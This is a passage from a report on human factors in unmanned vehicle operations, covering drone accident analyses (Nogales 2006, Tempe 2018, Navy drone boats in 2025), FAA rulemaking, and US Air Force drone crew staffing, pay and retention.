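Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through the automation instead of flying by hand. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups and many operators objected, because the proposed emphasis on simplified controls would effectively rule out traditional piloting. The objection is reasonable for close-range bridge inspection, where the pilot needs fine control, but weaker for a delivery fleet. Hand-flying skill fades without practice, so a well-tested command to return or land is probably safer in an emergency. The OFFSET commander whose drones were falling in the wind needed a working data link and a quick way to recall the others, and hand controls would have helped with one drone at most.

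Industry associations also complained that the proposal gave companies with existing waivers no clear way to move to the new rules. A company with a good record of flying four or six drones per pilot might have to justify its staffing again under different job titles.

Another dispute concerns right of way between drones and crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The proposal would require these aircraft to give way to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports and in certain busy airspace. But a crewed aircraft's pilot may not spot a small drone in time, and a coordinator monitoring many drones may not know that the aircraft is there. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a later review by the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the agency's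 planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft. As of 3 December 2026, the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July, and the FAA was legally required to issue it by 7 December.

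## Accident records

When unmanned vehicles in regular service crash, investigators record the causes. The US military calls an accident a mishap when its cost or the injuries it causes pass a set threshold. In 2004 the Army's most serious class covered mishaps that caused a death, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $1 million of damage, and its third class began at $20,000.

The quality of these records varies greatly. Williams (2004), an FAA researcher, collected several hundred from the military services for *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* and found that many were one-sentence descriptions. Until shortly before then, the Army had classed its drones as vehicles and treated their crashes like truck crashes. The Air Force investigated crashes in more depth but did not release its detailed reports to the public.

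### Coding 221 mishaps

In *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (2005), Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable examined 221 mishaps from fiscal years 1994 to 2003. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of an accident into four levels. Unsafe acts are the operator's errors and rule violations. Preconditions are conditions that make unsafe acts more likely, such as a confusing display or poor communication within the crew. The other two levels cover supervision and the wider organisation.

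Two raters coded the mishap reports, and one mishap could receive several codes. In Hobbs's example, the pilot shut down the engine while reaching for the landing gear switch. The slip would be coded as an unsafe act and the adjacent switches as a precondition. If a supervisor had set an unrealistic schedule, that would be a supervisory failure, and buying the console without trying it on pilots would be an organisational one.

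The researchers then linked the codes to HSI domains. In this example, the switches are a human factors engineering problem, while the schedule might be a manpower problem. The slip alone does not identify a domain, because a bad layout, poor training or exhaustion could each cause it. The codes for preconditions, supervision and organisation are therefore the most useful for preventing further accidents.

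As the journalist Charlotte Adams (2005) reported, the study found human factors in 133 of the 221 mishaps. The counts for each service below are calculated from the study's published percentages.

| Service | Mishaps | Mishaps with human factors on the operators' side |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 43 | 34 (79.1%) |
| Army | 51 | 20 (39.2%) |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 127 | 79 (62.2%) |
| All | 221 | 133 (60.2%) |

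Mechanical failure alone caused 70 of the mishaps (31.7 per cent). The remaining 18 presumably involved maintenance mistakes, since the 60.2 per cent includes only operator-related mishaps.

Air Force mishaps involved human factors twice as often as Army ones, but part of the difference could come from the Air Force's more thorough investigations. An investigator who interviews the crew and examines the console may discover a misleading menu, while one who writes a single sentence about a crash will probably record only that the engine stopped. The services also flew different aircraft with very different controls, so Air Force crews were not necessarily twice as error-prone.

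The raters found automation cited in 10 of the Air Force's 34 human-factors mishaps. This count probably understates automation's influence. Investigators are likely to mention an autopilot that behaved strangely, but less likely to notice that years of reliable automation had left a pilot out of practice, which was one of Bainbridge's main concerns.

HFACS also leaves out much of what a designer needs. Williams describes an Army study in which Manning and colleagues coded 56 accidents with both HFACS and the Army's own scheme. They found human error in 18. HFACS attributed a third of those to poor decisions and 22 per cent to skill errors, while the Army's scheme attributed 44 per cent to failures in standards and 33 per cent to failures of leadership. Both descriptions might be accurate, but neither identified a specific fault in a control station, so Williams went back to the accident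 records to look for such faults.

### One cause or several

The Pentagon's *UAV Reliability Study* of 2003 attributed only 17 per cent of mishaps to human error. According to Charlotte Adams, other studies had put the figure between 34 and 51 per cent. Tvaryanas and his colleagues put it at 60 per cent. Much of the difference from the Pentagon's figure arises because they could assign several causes to each accident, while the Pentagon study assigned only one.

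Suppose an engine loses power and the pilot, misled by the display, turns away from the only runway within reach. If each accident can have only one cause, this one is an engine failure. An HFACS rater would also record the pilot's decision and the display. If, out of 100 accidents, 17 begin with an operator's mistake, 43 begin with a broken part and get worse because of a crew error, and 40 involve no operator error, then human error is the cause of 17 per cent under the single-cause method and a factor in 60 per cent under HFACS. The real overlap between mechanical failure and operator error may have been different, because the two studies did not cover exactly the same accidents.

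The lower figure can show an engineer what most often starts an accident, but the higher figure is more useful to an HSI team because it includes accidents that a better display or a better-trained crew might have prevented.

Mechanical failures can also result from decisions that people made long before the flight. In Guy Norris's report on the Pentagon study for *Flight International*'s website, the defence official Dyke Weatherington said that in pursuit of a lower price "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". Williams gives wooden propellers and poor sealing against water as examples. It makes sense to leave these problems out of the human-factors count because no operator could have corrected them during a flight, but a programme manager could have corrected them earlier.

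### Landing by hand and landing automatically

Comparing the Army's Hunter with its smaller Shadow provides a rough real-world test of the choice in the automatic-landing design example. An external pilot landed the Hunter by eye from beside the runway, while the Shadow took off from a launcher and landed automatically. The table shows Williams's counts for these two aircraft and two other types. An accident can appear in more than one column.

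| Aircraft | How it landed | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) |
| Shadow | Automatic system | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), not counting the landing system |
| Pioneer | External pilot | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) |
| Predator | Pilot in the station, using a camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) |

External pilots made errors in seven Hunter landings and three take-offs. One reason is that when the aircraft flies towards the pilot, left and right on the hand-held controller are reversed. If these were ten separate accidents, excluding them leaves 22, of which 5 (23 per cent) involved human factors. That is very close to the Shadow's share, so it is plausible that the landing method explains most of the difference between the two aircraft.

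However, the Shadow's landing system failed in 6 of its 24 accidents. Adding these to the five with human factors gives as many as 11 accidents, or 46 per cent, almost the same as the Hunter's 47 per cent. Automation clearly changed the kind of landing accident the Army had, but these counts do not establish that it made landing accidents less common.

To find that out, Williams would have needed the number of landings each aircraft made. A cause's share of accidents, unlike its rate, can fall just because other causes become more common. The Navy's Pioneer also had external pilots, and landing errors accounted for 46 of its 68 human-factors accidents. Yet human factors accounted for only 28 per cent of all its accidents, because the aircraft itself failed so often.

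The Hunter was also heavier than the Shadow, at about 1,600 pounds compared with 330, and had two engines. One person classified all the accidents, partly by judgement. The comparison is a good reason for a programme to examine automatic landing, but the programme would need to know the number of failures per thousand landings to decide whether to buy it.

### Commands the crew could not see

Several of the accidents Williams describes have no close equivalent in crewed aircraft. In one, a Shadow was damaged when its landing system failed. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the aircraft's broken antenna did not receive it. While the control software was still waiting for a reply, the crew took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land. The second aircraft received the command, stopped its engine and crashed too. The crew had skipped part of a checklist, but the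 display also gave no clear sign that the command was still active.

A Global Hawk, the most automated aircraft in the review, landed at an alternate airport, and its crew told it to taxi. A software fault had put a taxi speed of 155 knots in the mission plan. The crew didn't know this, and the aircraft accelerated until it ran off the runway at a turn. Automation had moved the error from the flight to the planning, where people spent weeks writing and checking the plan without finding it.

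Ground handling had damaged the antennas on a Navy Fire Scout helicopter, so its altimeter read two feet while the aircraft hovered at 500 feet. When the crew commanded it to land, the helicopter descended two feet, registered a landing and switched off its engine. A Predator pilot accidentally ran a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. The designers had left the command for this program unprotected.

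Williams concluded that most of these crews had come to command their aircraft more than fly them, and that displays should therefore make clear what a vehicle has been told to do. This is convincing, and a design team can act on it before having any accidents of its own. Williams also thought that an analysis of the interfaces and procedures could have anticipated many of the accidents. This is harder to judge, because such an analysis would have produced a long list of possible errors, most of which never caused a crash, and the important ones are much easier to pick out afterwards.

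### Nogales, 2006

A Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in the early hours of 25 April 2006. It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the aircraft had lost engine power because of the position of a lever (*Safety Recommendation*, 2007).

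The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the camera console. Both consoles had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle to lock the setting. If the lever was still in the middle when the pilot took control from that console, the engine would stop.

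The pilot's console froze during the flight. The pilot phoned an instructor in another building, then switched control to the camera console without using the checklist, which called for matching the levers. The fuel valve closed. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, because the camera console was not showing engine data and the station sounded the same tone for every fault. The pilot could not tell whether the camera console had frozen too.

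With the engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down its satellite link and transponder to save power. The pilot sent it onto its lost-link route, but it glided too low to receive radio commands and could not restart its engine by itself. Air traffic controllers could no longer track it. The NTSB judged that a pilot who quickly recognised the engine failure should have been able to restart the engine.

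Five HSI domains had failed:

- Human factors engineering had produced a lever with two functions, and alerts that did not identify the fault.
- The training records did not show which emergencies the pilot had practised.
- On the personnel side, the agency required 200 hours on unmanned aircraft but none on a particular model. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, which had no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B.
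- In manpower, a single pilot was on duty without a backup. The agency's approval for this pilot to fly required an instructor in the control station, and the instructor was elsewhere.
- In safety, the agency had no systematic process for assessing hazards. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice that day before take-off, and staff had responded by swapping a circuit board between the two consoles and launching.

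The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor. A database that allows only one cause per accident would therefore list the crash as human error. But the first of the board's 17 recommendations to the agency was to have the manufacturer modify the system to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. After the crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer of control when the lever positions did not match, which would protect a pilot who forgets the checklist.

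People had been warned about the lever before the Nogales crash, so the danger was not apparent only in hindsight. In July 2004 the engine of a very similar aircraft, an Altair on trial with the Coast Guard, stopped for the same reason during a change of console. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. Williams described the incident in a report published 16 months before the Nogales crash. The checklist also shows that somebody knew the levers could be in different positions and relied on the pilot to remember this.

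### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel, so the car was not unmanned, but the employee's job was supervisory control, like that of many remote operators. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

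| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, after which an attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
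| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left |

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, among vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it never predicted the path correctly. It also could not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing this.

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent stops and the operator could take over if the danger was real. After the delay, the software was programmed not to brake hard if braking could only make the collision less severe. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, so even an operator who reacted the instant the software detected the danger could not have stopped in time. The design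 therefore worked only if the operator noticed the pedestrian before the software detected the emergency. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system to avoid radar interference. Tests after the crash suggest that this system would have prevented the collision or reduced its speed.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

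The tablet's data show that the operator was not using it at the time of the crash, so the colleague's absence probably mattered more than the added work. Few employees would watch a television show for 40 minutes next to a colleague, although a second person would often have been looking at the laptop and might also have missed the pedestrian. One accident can't prove that a second person would have prevented it. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, a period that included both one-person and two-person crews. Comparing the violations per hour for the two crew sizes would give better evidence than the crash does.

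The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and considered it a typical effect of automation complacency, which laboratory experiments had already demonstrated. The operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down. The company had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings.

Human factors engineering failed because the operator had a long monitoring task and little support, manpower because the division had removed the operator's colleague, and safety because the division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Training is a less likely cause. It lasted at least three weeks and included practice with dummy pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors.

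### Two accidents with drone boats, 2025

The US Navy had two accidents within weeks while testing small unmanned boats. On 23 June 2025 (AI Incident Database, 2026), a support boat was towing a drone made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. Someone had reportedly started the drone's engine by accidentally sending a command.

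In July, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat struck the stalled boat's side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes this as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two unmanned vessels.

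The most detailed account is a Reuters investigation, which Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). An anonymous person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

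The account comes from one anonymous source, so any diagnosis is provisional. If it is right, human factors engineering failed in the towing accident, because a single mistaken command could start the engine of a boat under tow. The crews of the two Shadows had a similar problem when a command took effect on a vehicle unexpectedly. Safety failed in both boat accidents. A physical lock on the engine could have protected the captain, and a rule that all other boats stop when one stalls might have prevented the collision. It is impossible to tell whether training or staffing also failed without knowing who was supervising the boats, how many boats each person supervised and what their displays showed.

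### Whether the pattern has held

Later studies generally found that equipment failure is the most common cause of drone accidents and that people contribute to a large share of them. Their findings differ more on which human failures matter most. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) looked for recurring combinations of failures in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. They found that weaknesses in the organisation and the technology lay behind the operators' errors. In a 2025 paper on accidents from 2008 to 2019, Richardson instead found that most of the human-factors accidents were coded as involving unsafe acts, the level closest to the operator.

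This does not necessarily mean that organisations improved while pilots got worse, because Richardson's accidents may have had shorter reports. An unsafe act is the easiest human cause to find, since it happens just before the crash and often leaves a trace in the data. Finding an organisational cause takes interviews, purchase records and time. For an HSI team, a long list of unsafe acts is a reason to investigate further, as the NTSB did at Nogales, before ordering more training.

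Richardson also expects human factors to cause a growing share of accidents as the technology improves. This happened in crewed aviation, where Williams cites estimates that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. The share can rise because aircraft have become more reliable. If a fleet has 40 accidents a year from mechanical failure and 20 from human error, and better engines cut the mechanical ones to 10, the human share doubles from a third to two-thirds even though the number of human-error accidents is still 20.

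Accident rates would show whether flying drones has become safer, but they are harder to find than shares. In the early 2000s, US military drones had mishap rates roughly 30 to 300 times that of general aviation, depending on the type of drone. The Pentagon's reliability study concluded that drones needed to improve by one or two orders of magnitude to be as safe as crewed aircraft. Rates generally fell as each type matured. A fair comparison with today's rates would need the same accident classes, but those classes depend on repair costs, which change with prices.

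Raw accident totals can be misleading. Kelley, Curry and Feltman (2020), in *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents*, obtained reports of 288 Army accidents between 2010 and 2015, or 48 a year. The earlier study had 51 Army mishaps over ten years, or about five a year. Safety could have improved greatly despite this ninefold rise in the annual count, because the Army had far more drones by 2010 and flew them much more, and the two studies may have included different classes of accident. Data on flight hours would settle part of the question. For HSI, it would be more useful to have those hours broken down by crew size, control station and number of vehicles per operator, because without that breakdown nobody can tell whether smaller crews have more accidents per hour.

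### Accidents that people prevented

When the Altair's engine stopped in 2004, the crew restarted it and the flight continued. Williams learned of the incident through a personal communication and could not count it as an accident. The Nogales crash began the same way, and investigators examined it for more than a year. A study limited to accidents would have included Nogales, where a person stopped the engine, but missed the Altair flight, where the crew saved the aircraft.

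Accident records leave out the failures that operators recover from, and this omission matters most when a programme is deciding whether to remove people. Suppose the automation on a fleet fails 200 times in 100,000 flight hours, and operators recover the vehicle 190 times. The ten crashes all enter the accident record, probably with a code for an operator who responded too late. The record would then list human error as a factor in every accident, and replacing the operators would appear to improve safety. But if nothing else could have recovered the vehicles, removing the operators would have led to 200 crashes.

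It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and give operators too much credit, because they cause some of the problems they later correct. If a pilot mistakenly shuts off an engine and then restarts it, the recovery is not evidence in favour of having a pilot. A fair count would include both the failures that people caused and recovered from and the automation failures they caught.

Some of the necessary data already exists. The Nogales control station's logbook recorded the nine console freezes, most of which had not led to a crash. Uber's operators routinely tagged unexpected behaviour by the car. A service that combined such logs with flight hours could estimate how often its operators rescue a vehicle, how often they endanger one, and whether either rate changes when it reduces the crew.

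## Staffing records and surveys of crews

In its *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), the U.S. Air Force expected unmanned systems to help produce a "leaner, more adaptable and efficient air force". Ten years later it had many more drone crews and still could not fill its posts.

### How many people a patrol needs

The Air Force measures Reaper operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over a region almost continuously. Published figures for the number of people per patrol differ a hundredfold, mainly because they include different staff. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, covers only the aircrew, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* and Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* add support staff.

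| Staff included | People per patrol | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot and sensor operator at the controls | 2 | Basic Reaper crew |
| All the pilots and sensor operators who share one Predator or Reaper patrol | 20 | Norton |
| Aircrew and support staff for one Predator or Reaper patrol | About 170 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Airmen "in various capacities" behind one patrol | Nearly 200 | Creech Air Force Base |
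| Staff for one patrol by the larger Global Hawk, including some 160 imagery analysts | About 260 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

Creech, a Nevada base that flies many of the patrols, published its figure to counter the belief that these aircraft need fewer people. In *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, Clausen counts more than 30 career fields among the airmen involved.

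Ten people for each seat is nearly twice the 5.25 in the automatic-landing example. Norton explains that the higher ratio allows for leave, days off, administrative duties and professional education. Ten pilots who share a 168-hour week average 16.8 hours each at the controls, but briefings and handovers take more of their time. A replacement aircraft also has to set off before the previous one leaves, so two crews may be flying for the same patrol at once.

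Even the figure of 20 leaves out some aircrew. At ten pilots each, 60 patrols need 600 pilots. In 2015, when the Air Force flew 60 patrols, it had 908 active-duty pilots for Predators and Reapers and wanted more, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The other pilots were presumably teaching, launching and recovering aircraft, or working in headquarters.

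Comparisons with crewed aircraft can also mislead. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs*, a 2018 news report, cites General Kwast's estimate that crewed aviation has roughly 1.5 people per aircraft, while a drone takes about ten to operate at any given time. The 1.5 figure must count only aircrew, since maintaining a fighter takes many more people than that.

The comparison also ignores how long each aircraft flies. A continuous patrol adds up to 8,760 hours a year, or 876 for each of ten pilots. If a fighter flew 300 hours a year, its 1.5 pilots would average 200 hours each. Each drone pilot would then fly over four times as many hours as each fighter pilot, even though the drone has more pilots per aircraft. Rob Perrin, a navigator who volunteered to retrain on the Predator, explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft can stay in the air when a crew's duty day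 ends because a fresh crew can take over.

Unmanned aircraft need more people than crewed aircraft to keep one aircraft in the air, but not necessarily more for each hour of flying. Much of the extra staffing supports flights that last longer than a crewed aircraft could manage.

### Where the work goes

Some of the work stays at the forward base. AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* reports that James Slife, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, objected to the Reaper's launch-and-recovery crews, its long runways, and the mobile air conditioning its electronics need on the ground.

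Maintenance staff are easy to miss in a headcount of airmen because many are contractors. In 2009, according to the Air Force's flight plan, contractors did 75 per cent of Air Combat Command's flight-line maintenance on Predators and Reapers, and all of Special Operations Command's. Contractors do not count towards the service's permitted number of military personnel, so the headcount can fall when they take over airmen's work, even if just as many people repair the aircraft. The Air Force favoured replacing the contractors with airmen, which would have raised the headcount without adding any work.

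Communications costs include satellite capacity as well as the salaries of the people who run the networks. The flight plan estimated that commercial satellite time for 50 patrols would cost about $25 million a year. The flow of information had also led to a new post, the mission intelligence coordinator, who helps the crew combine data from many sources and would still be needed if the flying were automated.

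Imagery analysts, who may never handle the aircraft, are the largest group behind a Global Hawk patrol, making up about 160 of its 260 people, or 62 per cent. The flight plan acknowledged that technology was outpacing the Air Force's ability to find and train analysts, and proposed research into automating their more laborious tasks. Longer flights and extra cameras produce more to analyse, so improving the aircraft can increase the number of people a programme needs.

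Small drones can have the opposite problem, where people do the work but no post exists for it. The Air Force treated flying them as an additional duty for people such as base security staff, and the operator was usually also the maintainer. This added significant work for their units that a count of drone operators would not include. When the Air Force tried the ScanEagle, a somewhat larger drone, it found that the aircraft needed dedicated operators and maintainers.

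Some proposals would save money without reducing the number of people needed. Norton calculated that using government civilians for part of launch and recovery would save about $25.65 million over the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. Using them for other flying from the United States, such as the transit to the target area, would save another $68.3 million. Most of that comes from paying a civilian less than a military officer for the same hours.

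### Posts the Air Force could not fill

The Air Force works out how many posts it needs. Congress funds some of these, which become authorised posts, and the Air Force then assigns trained people to as many of them as it can. GAO compared the number of authorised posts with the number of people in them, excluding students.

| Active-duty Predator and Reaper crews | Authorised posts | People in post | Unfilled |
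|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots, September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators, September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |

The number of pilots grew by 45 per cent in four years and the number of posts by 41 per cent, so the gap barely narrowed. If the Air Force had kept its 2015 target, it would have had 152 more pilots than posts by 2019. The gap for sensor operators was under 10 per cent in fiscal year 2016 and then widened.

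Much of the increase came from a decision to give crews regular time away from combat, which takes more units. Reaper units had been in combat continuously since 2007 because they fought from their home bases and so never returned from a deployment. In January 2017 the Air Force approved a "combat-to-dwell" policy, under which units would alternate between combat and periods of training and leave. It planned to finish the change in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the Air Force had no overall measure of whether it was recruiting and keeping enough people to do so.

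A shortage measured against such a target is real, but its size depends on policy. Cancelling the rest periods would have reduced the required number of pilots, and so the reported shortage, but the crews would have been just as tired. The hours each person spends on combat shifts would be a better measure of strain.

A filled post can also hide a shortage elsewhere. In an earlier report, GAO found that 37 per cent of the pilots in drone posts in March 2016 were on temporary assignment from crewed aircraft. They kept the patrols going, but the crewed-aircraft communities were temporarily without them.

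The shortage also slowed the training of new crews, because the training unit drew its instructors from the same small workforce. In September 2019, Holloman Air Force Base, the largest Reaper school, had filled 75 per cent of its pilot instructor posts and 58 per cent of its sensor operator instructor posts. There were also too few posts, because the Air Force had based the number on a 49-day course from 2009 and the course had since grown to 83 days. By July 2019, contractors were giving 53 per cent of the instruction and military staff 27 per cent, while the remaining 20 per cent did not take place.

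The Air Force also tried to reduce demand, and in 2015 the Pentagon let it cut its patrols from 65 to 60. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the service was then training 180 active-duty drone pilots a year but needed 300. Holloman Air Force Base's *Air Force moves to bring about RPA mission relief* quotes the chief of staff, Mark Welsh, as saying that meeting commanders' demands for so long had reduced the service's ability to train.

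But commanders did not want fewer patrols. Within months the Pentagon planned to raise the total to 90 by 2019, with the Army, special operations forces and contractors flying the additional patrols, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force planned to add 2,500 to 3,000 airmen to its own drone force, according to Design World.

### Pay, bonuses and who stays

In January 2015 the Air Force approved raising drone pilots' monthly aviation pay from $650 to $1,500, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force later offered retention bonuses of up to $35,000 a year. People who had trained only as drone pilots had a career path that dated from 2010, and the first of them completed their service commitments in 2019. GAO therefore could not calculate the usual retention rates for them and used the share who accepted a bonus instead. For sensor operators, GAO had re-enlistment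 rates.

| Group and measure | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots with experience of crewed aircraft, accepting a bonus | 55% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Pilots trained only on drones, accepting a bonus | 47% | 63% | 55% | 53% |
| Sensor operators re-enlisting after their first term | 44% | 42% | 56% | 64% |
| Sensor operators re-enlisting after their second term | 54% | 60% | 80% | 79% |

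The years are fiscal years, and the sensor operators' figures for 2019 run only to May. The falling acceptance of bonuses among pilots trained only on drones is worrying, since they made up 64 per cent of Air Force drone pilots by December 2019, up from 18 per cent six years earlier. However, a pilot may refuse a bonus and stay anyway, to keep the option of leaving later, so the acceptance rates probably understate retention.

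Re-enlistment among sensor operators improved after the Air Force introduced extra monthly pay in November 2017 and bonuses the following autumn. The first-term rate rose from 42% (35 of 84 people) to 64% (77 of 120), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Pay is a plausible reason, but the Air Force offered it to everyone in the job at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Experienced sensor operators told GAO that the bonuses were too small to affect their decisions. Contractors were offering them salaries of over $100,000.

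Crews had complaints besides money. Base leaders told GAO that crews left, or moved to the Air National Guard, to get a break from combat. Leaders at another location blamed the lack of training and leadership opportunities, noting that Creech had hundreds of pilots but only one wing commander. Promotion seems to have been a smaller problem. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that drone pilots' promotion rates had risen and had been broadly similar to those of other pilots since 2013.

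The Air Force still offers remote pilots a bonus. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces FY26 aviation bonus* (2026) gives the top rate across all flying careers as $50,000 a year. It is unclear how much bonuses alone help retain experienced pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Offering Bonuses up to $600K for Aviators* (2026).

### Opening the job to enlisted pilots

Another way to fill pilot posts is to open them to enlisted personnel. Norton notes that an enlisted operator always costs less than an officer. The Air Force nevertheless reserved the job for officers, arguing that it carried an officer's responsibility. In December 2015 it announced an exception for the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons. Three sergeants later became the Air Force's first enlisted pilots since 1961, after training alongside officers throughout (Air Education and Training Command's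 *EPIC accomplishment for Air Force’s newest pilots*).

C4ISRNET's *Air Force previews plan to phase out enlisted drone pilots* reports that the Air Force aimed to train 100 enlisted drone pilots by 2020 but fell about 25 short. By then it was retiring the Global Hawk, and it decided to end the scheme. Air Force Times' *Plan to give enlisted pilots new jobs back on track after complaints* (2022) reports that leaders had promised the 74 affected pilots a choice between becoming officers and moving to other enlisted jobs. Many then found that they were too senior for most of the vacancies, and some who applied to become officers were immediately rejected. The Air Force's senior enlisted leader said that this had not been the intention and restored the original options.

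The scheme ended because the service had tied a new career to one type of aircraft; nothing in this account suggests that the enlisted pilots flew badly. In HSI terms, opening the posts solved an immediate manpower problem but created a personnel problem once the service began retiring the aircraft. A programme that creates a specialism should plan where its people will go next, particularly if it expects to replace its vehicles every few years.

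### One pilot for several aircraft

Multi-aircraft control was the Air Force's most direct attempt to reduce the number of pilots. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) describes a version that reached operational capability in March 2006 and flew a mission over Iraq. One pilot could attack a target with one Predator while controlling three others that flew near fixed targets. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator.

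The number of people at the controls of four aircraft would therefore fall from eight to five. With ten people for each seat, four patrols would need 50 aircrew instead of 80. But each patrol takes about 170 people in all, so having 30 fewer pilots would reduce the total of about 680 by only 4 per cent. The reduction matters more when pilots are in shortest supply. The estimate assumes that no two of the four aircraft will need the pilot's full attention at the same time.

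The 2009 flight plan predicted that multi-aircraft control would cut the operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 per cent, and that this and greater autonomy would overcome many of the manpower problems. The 40 per cent applied only to transit, so if transit made up a fifth of flying hours, the saving would be at most 8 per cent of all operator hours.

Multi-aircraft control seems to have been little used. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force once had a single console at Creech from which one pilot could control four Predators. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, told Janes (2019) that no user had adopted its multi-aircraft control system from several years earlier. Either this was a different system from the one that flew in 2006, or the earlier one never came into wide use. Between August 2015 and September 2019 the Air Force added 484 authorised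 pilot posts.

Combat demand is a plausible explanation. One pilot can supervise several aircraft while they cruise or watch a building, but crews supporting troops under fire need a pilot who is free immediately. A planner who cannot predict which patrol will become busy has to keep nearly as many pilots available as before.

The idea returned in December 2023, when Air Force Special Operations Command had one crew control three Reapers at once, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024). This time the aircraft shared a sensor operator as well as a pilot. The demonstration lasted about 30 minutes, according to SOFX's *AFSOC Advances with Three MQ-9 Reapers Controlled by Single Crew*, which is long enough to show that the controls work but not that a crew could sustain three patrols. The command also plans to replace the fixed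 control station with a new interface that reduces the size of a deployed crew, according to Cannon Air Force Base's *Understanding AFSOC’s Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*. If that succeeds, it may reduce staff at the forward base more than it reduces the number of pilots.

### Ships, ground vehicles and new careers

On a crewed ship, sailors spend much of their time maintaining machinery. An unmanned vessel has nobody aboard to clear a blocked filter, so either the machinery must run unattended for weeks or a repair team must reach it. Congress required the US Navy to demonstrate engines running for 720 hours (30 days) without human help before buying large unmanned ships. Prototypes have often carried small crews during trials, and smaller drone boats may need support boats like the one that capsized in the 2025 towing accident. Maintenance therefore tends to move to port, where people do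 it between voyages. Automation on the littoral combat ship left the Navy needing more staff than it had expected, which is a reason to test such plans before cutting posts.

Ground vehicles can have the same problem as early drones. In US Army trials in 2020, two soldiers in the back of a crewed vehicle operated each robotic combat vehicle, one driving and the other handling the sensors and weapon. That puts fewer people at the controls than a tank's crew of four, but the crew also refuel the tank, repair its tracks and keep watch at night. A robot's two operators would have to leave their own vehicle to do these jobs, or somebody else would have to do them.

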